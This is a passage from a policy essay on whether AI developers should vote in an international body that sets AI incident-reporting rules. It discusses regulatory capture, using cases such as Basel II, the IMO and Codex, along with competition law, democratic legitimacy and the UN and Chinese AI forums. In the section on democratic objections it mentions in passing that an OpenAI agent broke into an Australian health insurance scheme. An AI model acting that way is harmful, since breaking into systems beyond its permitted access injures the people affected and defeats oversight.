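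A body that is unsure about developers' motives should be less willing to hand over a decision than their average bias suggests. Suppose the body thinks it equally likely that the developer shares its aims completely and that the developer wants 50 extra hours. The average bias is 25 hours, which is below the 29-hour threshold. The expected loss from letting the developer decide is still 0.125, 50% more than the loss from deciding blind, because large misses count for so much.

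The form of the decision also matters, because a deadline can take any value, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a release can only say yes or no. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on yes-or-no decisions, finds that when the decision-maker has no information of its own, asking the expert can lead to the same outcome as letting the expert decide. Dessein's advantage for handing over the decision then disappears. A more biased expert also gets more bad projects accepted. The model therefore gives governments little reason to surrender the final decision on releases, even to a developer with a small bias.

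Real incident rules have many parts besides the deadline, such as what counts as an incident, who receives the report and whether the public can read it. A developer's bias can be small on one part and large on another. Companies and regulators both want a report format that software can read, so a body could safely let developers write it. Letting developers decide whether reports are published is riskier, because a published report can drive away a company's customers and lead to lawsuits.

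The body may also find it easier to learn the truth when a decision has several parts. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that, in such cases, two informed experts can often reveal everything they know, even if both are heavily biased. The decision-maker relies on each expert only for the combination of issues on which that expert's interests match its own. For example, a body might rely on a developer about how long an investigation takes and on a public tester about how much harm a delay does. Like the simpler version with two experts, this requires a second party that knows the facts, and in 2026 most potential second parties can see them only with a developer's permission.

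## Regulatory capture and the evidence for it

Developers know the most about AI incidents and have the most to lose from a strict rule on reporting them. Critics of giving developers a seat on an international body expect them to repeatedly talk its officials into weaker rules, which the critics call regulatory capture. Capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Suppose the body adopts a reporting deadline of 60 hours when 50 would have served the public better. The companies may have talked its officials into it, or the officials may have made an honest mistake.

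### What would prove capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He saw the state's power to compel people as a resource that an industry can use. He expected established firms to prefer rules that keep rivals out over subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that take a share of the money. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Another was a rule in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s that let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

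Stigler thought researchers should work out the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking at who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners is bound to find some. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

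1. say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for evidence to prove them wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

By this standard, an industry's participation proves little. If OpenAI's engineers helped draft the 60-hour deadline, they had a chance to weaken it, but they may instead have explained how long an investigation takes. OpenAI's approval of the result also proves little, because companies often welcome rules that are clear or that restrain careless competitors, and the public may benefit from the same rules.

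Carpenter and Moss show how easily people mistake a motive for proof. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission, because the commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected the commission to come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss consider proof of industry action elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which may be the best-documented American case. They accept that requiring such proof will miss some real cases. A developer that persuades an official in private may leave no trace, so a lack of proof does not show that a body is independent.

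Capture is also hard to identify because the benchmark is the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could instead use the statutes an agency is supposed to carry out. An international AI body could be judged against its founding mandate, provided the mandate stated the purpose of incident reports.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. A deadline that is ten hours too long would be weak capture. A rule that excluded nearly every incident and protected companies from lawsuits might be strong. Stigler worried mostly about rules that were too restrictive, but an industry can also get rules loosened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and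 Moss call corrosive capture.

### How companies influence rules

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how regulatory capture might happen in American AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others. The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Counts of the interviewees' answers show which kinds of influence these experts thought important, but not how often each kind works.

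Interviewees raised agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. Companies can influence which problems officials think about, for instance by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race, or by publishing their own safety practices as a model for the law. In an international body, developers might propose starting with a common report format. That would be useful, but it could also occupy the experts for two years without any discussion of penalties.

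Control of information came up in nine. Companies hold back some facts and publicise others, and an interested expert has reason to exaggerate, as the advice model in the previous section shows. In 2010, for example, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large banks, predicted that raising banks' capital requirements by 2% would cut economic output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. Regulators estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years, about an eighth as much. They could contradict the banks because they had their own economists and data. Most governments lack comparable expertise and data on frontier AI.

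Written comments are an easier form of influence to study because US agencies publish them. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 comments on the drafts. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses asked for, but did not do so for other groups. This is evidence of influence, though businesses may have won some of those changes by pointing out real errors.

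In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI policy proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with technical material. It also cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. These results are reassuring about public comments, but a developer's most valuable information is in logs that it cannot cite because it has not published them.

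Companies can also influence regulators by hiring them, or by employing people who later become regulators. An official who hopes for a job at Google may not want to offend it, and a former Google engineer may stay loyal to the company without noticing. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought such moves had mattered little so far but would become more common once AI rules were in force. An AI body could forbid its staff to take industry jobs for a few years after leaving, but that would make it harder to recruit people who can test a frontier model.

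Funding can influence the body itself or the people who advise it. Influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in ten interviews. States can also gain influence through funding. According to Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change*, five states with large commercial ship registries supplied 43.5% of member states' contributions to the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

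A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect, because officials may adopt an industry's assumptions without realising it. In seven interviews, experts worried that policymakers defer to the people who build AI or to famous chief executives. An official who has spent years among engineers may treat every incident during a test as a technical fault and never ask whether the company should have run the test. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if companies had deliberately created the outlook for their own benefit and it had harmed the public.

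Established companies can support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives American drug approval and the 2010 bank reforms as examples, because large firms could bear the costs more easily than small ones. If monitoring and reporting cost every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 10%. The rule might still be worth having, since a small company's AI agent can do as much damage as a large company's.

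### Company staff in national delegations

A company without its own seat at an international meeting can still attend if a government puts the company's employees in the national delegation. This is common at the IMO, the UN agency that regulates shipping. The think tank InfluenceMap found in 2017 that 31 of 100 states at a meeting of the agency's environment committee had brought business representatives, according to DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry*. At the committee's July 2017 meeting, Brazil brought five advisers from Vale, a multinational with large shipping interests, and eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives worked for the private company that runs its ship registry, according to a Transparency International study cited by Bunker Index (2018). Transparency International also found that such delegates could determine their government's position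 and that no conflict-of-interest rules applied to them.

One of the InfluenceMap report's authors said that the industry had "completely captured" the IMO's policymaking bodies. But the number of business delegates is a poor guide to who decides, because it doesn't measure what those delegates changed. In 2021 the Marshall Islands joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a charge of $100 on each tonne of ships' greenhouse gas emissions, a far more ambitious climate policy than most states wanted. The industry was also divided, and InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* names Maersk and Stena Line among the companies that appeared to favour stronger action. In October 2025 states voted to postpone a decision on a global carbon price for shipping. The main shipowners' association had supported the plan, and the US government had campaigned against it. Hendriksen (2022), in *Navigating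 norms and invisible rules*, argues that the IMO's established norms affect how much power business has there.

Similar evidence comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that sets food standards. Its standards are voluntary, but countries rely on them in trade disputes. During a Codex review of a baby food standard, 81% of the national delegations that attended most regularly included people from the private sector, and about 60% of the observer organisations were business associations. In the committee that wrote guidelines for front-of-pack nutrition labels between 2016 and 2023, industry supplied 16% of the people in national delegations and 84% of the observers.

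Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* says that consumer groups can also attend and that government delegations make the final decisions. This is only partly convincing, because some of those delegations include industry staff. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries lets consumer and industry representatives join its Codex delegation as advisers, but requires everyone in it to promote New Zealand's interests. An adviser from a dairy company could sincerely believe that whatever helps dairy exports helps the country.

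The IMO and Codex figures do not establish capture, because they do not compare the standards with what the bodies would have adopted without industry. But they do show that refusing companies a seat may achieve little. The United States could send OpenAI's staff to an AI body as advisers, China could send staff from its own developers, and the record would show only how each government voted. The tobacco treaty's guidelines ask governments not to include tobacco industry staff in their delegations. An AI body that excluded developers would need a similar rule, or at least a public list of each delegate's employer.

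### The Basel Committee: influence without a seat

Banks have no seat on the Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and supervisors. The Committee decides how much capital banks should hold. Capital is mostly money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and banks generally want to hold less of it because borrowing is cheaper. In 1999 the Committee published its aims for a new agreement, Basel II. It wanted to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as before, make competition more equal and cover more kinds of risk.

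Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that Basel II missed all of these aims because large international banks reached the regulators first. He traced the negotiations through documents and interviews:

- The IIF had close personal ties to the Committee, and a former chairman of the Committee had helped to found it. It set up a group to advise on Basel II before negotiations began.
- From 1997 the IIF asked regulators to let large banks calculate their risks with their own models. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve had doubts, and the first draft in 1999 gave the idea only a few paragraphs.
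- By mid-2000 every member of the Committee supported the idea.
- Small banks and developing countries learned how far it had gone from the second draft, in 2001. They objected, but the regulators and large banks had already invested too much to start again.

A 2006 impact study estimated that banks using the most advanced version of these models would need up to 26.7% less capital, while banks using the standard method would need 1.7% more. Part of this gap came from the rules for securities built from pools of loans. Under the 1999 draft, a bank holding $100 of the safest-rated securities would have counted 20% of their value as risky and held 8% of that amount as capital, or $1.60. Under the final agreement, banks with their own models counted 7% and held 56 cents, while banks on the standard method still needed $1.60. These securities caused some of the largest losses in the financial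 crisis that began in 2007.

This comes closer to proof than the figures from the IMO and Codex. Lall measures the rules against the Committee's own aims, shows that the rules moved away from those aims, and documents what the banks did to cause the shift. A former Committee member told him that the industry had convinced regulators to lower the capital charge for instruments such as credit derivatives, which later turned out to be riskier than they had thought. But Lall set out to explain a failure, so he concentrated on provisions where the banks got what they wanted, which makes it hard to know how often they lost.

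Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations. He agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but found that access did not always give them influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. These findings make it hard to describe the whole Committee as captured. They don't refute Lall's account of the provisions he examined, because a committee can resist lobbyists on most points and still give way on the most important one.

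Votes on international banking rules provide some evidence of regulatory capture. *The political economy of financial regulation* used leaked voting records and regulators' speeches to compare the positions of regulators and banks on Basel II and its successor, Basel III. It found that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. The effect came mainly from regulators who had previously worked at large banks, which suggests that hiring matters. Some of the agreement could still have an innocent explanation, since trouble at a country's largest bank would hurt its whole economy.

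The verdict on Basel III, which regulators negotiated after the financial crisis, also depends on the benchmark. Basel III raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, or to 7% with an additional buffer. Commain (2022) notes that it also included demanding new tools that the financial industry strongly opposed. Lall still counts it as a failure, because the banks won concessions and long delays, and economists at the Bank of England thought the capital ratio should have been at least twice as high. The new rules served the public better than Basel II did, but they may have fallen well short of what regulators would have adopted without the lobbying, which would make this a case of weak capture.

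Lall's account also suggests that banks had less influence when political leaders handled reform in public. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, under pressure from angry voters, took charge of bank reform and demanded tougher rules. The banks regained influence in 2010, once the work had returned to the Committee's closed meetings. An AI body might follow the same course. Leaders at a summit might promise tough rules after a serious incident, and a committee might weaken them a year later by defining "incident" narrowly.

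### The charges against AI developers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of frontier AI that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. But in early 2024, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. There was little regulation to capture at the time. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One expert said large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would force their rivals to catch up.

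*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common cases involved claims about regulation, such as that it stifles innovation, and attempts to avoid existing laws. These findings show that journalists report many kinds of industry pressure, but not how often that pressure changed a rule. Breaking an existing law, such as copyright law, is also not in itself regulatory capture.

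Some of the loudest accusations in 2026 came from people with a stake in the outcome. When the dominant American labs were planning their Standards Authority, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused them of being a "cartel". Leading companies that define the rules for everybody could choose tests that smaller competitors cannot afford. But Cohere competes with these labs. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) warned governments against renting AI from a few central providers and recommended systems that customers control themselves, which is what Cohere sells. He would therefore profit if governments believed his argument, though it may still be right.

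David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined in November as "regulatory capture," according to Axios. Sacks had made a similar accusation in 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, and the administration he advises has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei has an interest too, because Anthropic already does some of what his plan would require, so it would pay less than others to comply.

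Neither accusation meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture yet, because no policy has changed. The companies' standards body has not published any standards, and Congress has not passed Amodei's plan. The accusations are better understood as predictions, which depend on who would bear the costs.

Parts of Amodei's plan would burden the leaders most, such as the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The open models that Britain's institute tested were only four to seven months behind at hacking, so if the wait applied only to the leaders, their competitors could use it to close much of that gap. A company trying to shut out its rivals would have little reason to propose a rule that helps them.

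Other rules could hurt smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights. A requirement to pass expensive tests before release would be hardest on companies with little revenue. A requirement that developers be able to switch off every copy of a model would effectively ban open weights, since developers cannot recall weights once they are published. The Paris Declaration avoids this problem by covering only operations within a developer's control. If a body gave seats only to closed developers, it might adopt the stricter wording, either because it overlooked the effect on open developers or because its members wanted to exclude them.

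Companies can also use accusations of capture to oppose regulation, a tactic that the essay *Reverse regulatory capture* names in its title. The essay is a useful warning because a developer could defeat an incident rule by calling its supporters captured. Wei and colleagues similarly doubted the sincerity of some corporate accusations.

### When rivals agree on rules

Competition law creates a separate problem for developers that write rules together. Companies normally may not agree with rivals to restrict what they sell or to exclude a competitor, even if they call the agreement a safety standard. They have much more freedom to lobby governments together. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the US Supreme Court held that competition law does not forbid joint lobbying, even if the companies want to harm a rival.

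That protection is weaker inside a private standards body. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as lobbying because the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the outcome.

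Companies can also break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a legal minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement. AI developers that agreed never to report more than the minimum could face a similar case.

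The planned Standards Authority, which has no government supervisor, would have to be careful on both counts. It would be safer if it published its reasons, let other developers take part and left each company free to exceed the standard. An agreement among its three founders to delay new models would be riskier, since it would directly limit what they offer customers. A law that imposed the same delay would largely remove that risk.

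A body in which governments adopt the rules would therefore give developers more legal protection than a private one. Competition law would be less useful against capture, because developers could lobby the governments together for a rule that hurt their rivals. The body would have to rely more on its own voting and disclosure rules to prevent it.

### Would a seat make capture worse?

Supporters of a seat reply that capture also happens to bodies that exclude industry. The Basel evidence supports them, and critics say industry also captured the regulators of nuclear power before Fukushima and of aircraft before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Excluding developers might also give other interests more influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that lawyers, health care companies and other established groups have reasons to seek rules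 that protect them from AI. But this doesn't show that a vote would make capture less likely. Large banks influenced Basel II through early access and personal contacts, and a vote would have added to those advantages. A developer with a seat could still lobby governments at home, as developers did over the EU's AI Act.

Another reply is that costs would fall mainly on the largest companies, because only they train frontier models. This is true of rules that apply only above a high threshold. One of Wei's interviewees thought that worries about barriers to entry made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. However, global capital rules also mainly targeted the largest banks, and Basel II reduced their requirements while raising those of smaller banks, so the details of a rule can end up favoring the companies it targets. Thresholds can also catch more companies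 as computing gets cheaper, so a small developer that is exempt today may have to comply in a few years.

Supporters also argue, with good evidence, that open participation is easier to watch than lobbying. Yackee and Yackee could measure business influence because US agencies publish comments, while the study of Basel Committee votes had to rely on leaked records. Openness does not prevent influence, though. Anyone could find out that a ship registry's staff filled most of the Marshall Islands' delegation, and the IMO still let governments appoint whomever they liked. A body could get the same openness without giving developers a vote by publishing every draft, recording who asked for each change, and letting small developers and victims comment before the first text becomes hard to change.

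## Who is left out, and to whom the body answers

Suppose the developers in an international body hide nothing and vote for the reporting deadline they believe is best for everyone. This would not be capture, but a critic could still object that the people who live with the rule never chose the developers to decide it. A company would lack that mandate whether it voted for a stricter deadline than the public wanted or a looser one.

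This democratic objection has three premises:

1. The body's rules would affect people all over the world.
2. People affected by a decision should have a say in it, at least through representatives they can replace.
3. Developers answer to their owners, whom most of those people did not choose and cannot replace.

Subscribing to ChatGPT gives customers no say in what OpenAI must report, even though they have in a sense chosen the developer. Many of the Australians whose health insurance scheme an OpenAI agent broke into had probably not chosen OpenAI at all.

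Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, applies the objection to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Altman may be right, but engineering cannot settle how much harm is acceptable, and Austin points out that nobody elected Altman to decide. Austin makes a similar complaint about US officials who meet the companies in private.

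### Who counts as affected

The political theorist Robert Goodin tested the second premise in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He found it circular, because nobody can tell who is affected until they know what the group will decide, and that depends on who is in the group. An AI body that discusses only computer break-ins mainly affects people who run servers, but if it adds chatbots' advice to teenagers to its agenda, it affects parents too. Goodin concluded that the principle should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything.

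Taken literally, this principle would require a worldwide vote before anyone could set a reporting deadline. It would also make every national parliament whose laws affect foreigners illegitimate, and many critics think these consequences show that the principle is wrong. Goodin offered more practical alternatives, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate those it harms. Such limits are hard to set for AI agents, which can reach a server in any country, and compensation would have done little for Australia.

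Other theorists give a say only to people whom a rule binds. This seems to favour developers, since an incident rule would bind few others, but the say belongs to people rather than companies. OpenAI's engineers and shareholders can already vote for their own governments if they live in democracies, so giving the company a vote would represent them twice.

A workable version of the principle would require less than a vote for everyone. Any country could send a delegate or choose another country to speak for it. It could see drafts while they were still easy to change, ask for a review of a rule that failed its people, and receive a warning when an AI agent broke into its systems, even if it never joined the body.

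### Good results and the right to decide

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who decides, as when voters choose a parliament, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Independent central banks rely mostly on output legitimacy, because voters do not choose the banks' governors but may accept their decisions if inflation stays low. The argument from knowledge also rests on results, since developers could help the body pick a better deadline.

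However, people may disagree about which results are good. A large bank with its own security team might prefer one accurate report after three days, while a small health ministry might want a rough warning within hours, even if that means some false alarms. A developer can estimate how many false alarms each deadline would cause, but it has no special knowledge of how many the ministry should tolerate. Output legitimacy is therefore a stronger argument for letting developers advise and draft than for giving them a vote.

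Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the consent of states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people. They also thought global democracy was out of reach for now, so they proposed a set of standards that demands more than state consent but less than global democracy. The table applies these standards to a body in which six developers, five American and one Chinese, vote alongside 20 states.

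| Standard | What it requires | What six developers' votes would change |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Democratic states continue to consent to the body | States might leave if developers helped to outvote them |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The body does not persistently violate basic human rights | Probably nothing |
| Comparative benefit | The body provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not | The votes would have to improve on letting developers draft without voting |
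| Integrity | The body's conduct broadly matches its stated aims and procedures | A claim to act for all humanity would be harder to sustain |
| Transparency and accountability | Outsiders can get enough information to judge the body and can contest the terms on which it answers to them | Companies could press for secrecy to protect their trade secrets |

None of these standards rules out a vote for developers in principle. Comparative benefit is the hardest for supporters to meet, because developers can supply most of what they know by helping to draft the rules, without a vote. A body of 20 states without companies could also fail some of these standards, for example by meeting in secret, and it would leave out 173 of the UN's 193 members.

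### What states without developers want

Only a handful of countries have a frontier developer, but the governments of the others now take a close interest in AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Governments do not all want the same thing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared government statements at a UN meeting in July. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted international human rights law to underpin AI, while the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was access to AI and the ability to govern it.

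A country that mainly wants access to AI may welcome developers at the meeting because they supply it. It may also hesitate to vote against a company whose models or computing power it needs. Voting rules cannot remove that dependence, so developers would have some influence over poorer members even without a vote.

Görgen (2026) argues in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that governments of the Global South are already watching from outside while companies and the White House decide who will have authority over the models. He criticises the accord that American developers signed in September because it sends outside auditors' reports to a committee of each company's own board rather than to a public authority. If an AI agent broke into a ministry in Nairobi, the accord would give Kenya no right to see the auditors' findings.

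Civil society groups want binding duties as well as a place at the meeting. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked for binding public accountability standards and for benchmarks based on human rights law instead of metrics chosen by vendors. They also complained that the July meeting had too few women and Indigenous people and too little direct discussion between governments and everyone else. Voters did not choose these groups either, so the democratic objection would also count against giving them a deciding vote, though less against letting them speak for people whom governments ignore.

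### The UN's open forum

The July meeting was the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. The Dialogue is open to every member state and meets once a year for up to two days. Companies, universities and civil society can also take part. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) defines it as a platform for discussion and excludes military AI. The Dialogue does not adopt rules, so developers can speak there but have nothing to vote on.

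Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations came to Geneva for the UN Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) found that more than half of the written suggestions sent beforehand came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The United States did not attend. In September, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the UN Security Council that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

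The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI could do a great deal for development, but countries must weigh its risks and build skills and institutions as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI.
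- Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone would oppose these points, and they leave open what a company must report. Aneja and Gupta argue that the Dialogue paid too little attention to who causes the harms under discussion, including frontier developers, and that it has no enforcement authority. They want it to develop mandatory disclosures and tools that governments can use themselves, such as frameworks for reporting incidents.

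The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Companies and civil society can contribute, but governments will decide the final text. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue should continue.

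### The scientific panel's rules on interests

The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and report to the Dialogue. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The panel may not include UN employees or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation.

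The panel's rules do not exclude developers' employees, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds. In theory, six developers could supply 12 of the 40 experts if their staff had enough different nationalities. The resolution does not require the UN to publish members' conflict-of-interest disclosures, nor does it require a member with a conflict to stay out of a discussion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says governments left the panel's procedures vague because they could not agree on detailed principles. By contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy for the UN's climate panel.

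The AI panel's preliminary report in July did not include any declarations of members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, say this is not evidence of capture but want the panel to publish individual declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does. The report named its funders, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much they gave or on what conditions. (One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

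Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the report warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on such evidence. Developers can therefore influence the panel's findings without supplying any of its members. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not solve that problem, because the panel would still need independent access to models.

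### China's organisation and an American-led one

China has built its own alternative, which it first proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no role for companies. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the UN, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

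At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO's founders make up only 15% of the UN's members, though the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says every country is welcome to join.

Joining WAICO may put a country at odds with the United States. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the US State Department had drafted, but not sent, a letter warning 35 partner countries against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name WAICO. Asked about it in August, a Chinese spokesperson opposed "camp-based confrontation", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). If countries did have to choose, those without developers could be left with two incompatible definitions of an incident that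 they had no part in writing.

China would be unlikely to welcome OpenAI's proposal in May for a US-led body with China as a member. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in 2024 that China "firmly opposes" imposing rules written by a small number of countries on others, China Daily reported. In November 2026, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, China's foreign ministry rejected closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, according to Yicai (2026).

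Giving companies votes would make the proposal harder to accept. If the body's 20 states and six developers had one vote each, the United States and its companies would cast six votes, and China and its company two. Chinese officials could also doubt that the American companies would vote independently, after Washington made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June and asked two developers to withhold models from British testers in September. American officials would probably have similar doubts about a Chinese company.

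China joins Western-founded bodies when it sees an advantage. Its drug regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation in 2017, when foreign industry associations could still help draft guidelines but no longer had the final say. This suggests that Beijing might tolerate American developers as drafters, especially if Chinese developers could draft too, though U.S. government leadership would probably remain an obstacle.

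### Slow forums and unelected governments

Defenders of a smaller body that includes companies reply that universal forums are too slow. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) supports the Dialogue but accepts that including everyone makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all members will accept. If all goes well, governments will agree on a list of priorities in May 2027, about 20 months after they created the Dialogue. Developers may release several generations of models in that time.

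Broad membership does not always cause such delays. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments worked through the International Atomic Energy Agency to negotiate a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, and they adopted it within five months. Their fear and the treaty's narrow subject helped, and both could also help governments agree on a rule for AI incidents. A small group could also write the first draft, as long as other countries could change it before adoption.

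A second reply is that many governments have a poor claim to represent anyone. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates democracies, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. Giving each state one vote also distorts representation, because Nauru counts as much as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many people. These problems weaken the claim that a vote of governments expresses the will of the world's people, but they do not give companies a better claim, since shareholders are a smaller and less representative group than most electorates.

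A body could account for differences in population by copying the EU, where most laws need the support of 55% of member governments representing 65% of the population. China and India together have roughly 35% of the world's population, so the two could come close to blocking any rule. The formula would also give an autocratic government voting weight for its whole population, even though those people cannot remove it.

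## Nuclear power and aviation

Only governments vote on the international rules for nuclear power and aviation, which Altman named as precedents for AI. But companies do much of the checking that plants and aircraft are safe. The table lists the main bodies and agreements, including two that nuclear operators run.

| Body or agreement | Who votes | What companies do | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
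| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safeguards against weapons | States | Open their plants to inspectors | The agency reports the state to the UN Security Council |
| IAEA, safety standards | States | Advise their own governments | The agency gives advice |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | States | Carry prime responsibility for safety | Other states question the government |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), United States | Operators | Inspect one another | A worse rating, dearer insurance or suspension |
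| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Operators | Inspect one another | Pressure from other operators |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | States | Observe and supply experts | Other states restrict the country's airlines |

### The two halves of the nuclear agency

The IAEA, based in Vienna, had 178 member states in September 2023. A board of 35 governments takes most of its important decisions by simple majority, and no country has a veto. The agency has two very different jobs, as Trevor Findlay explains in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on lessons for AI.

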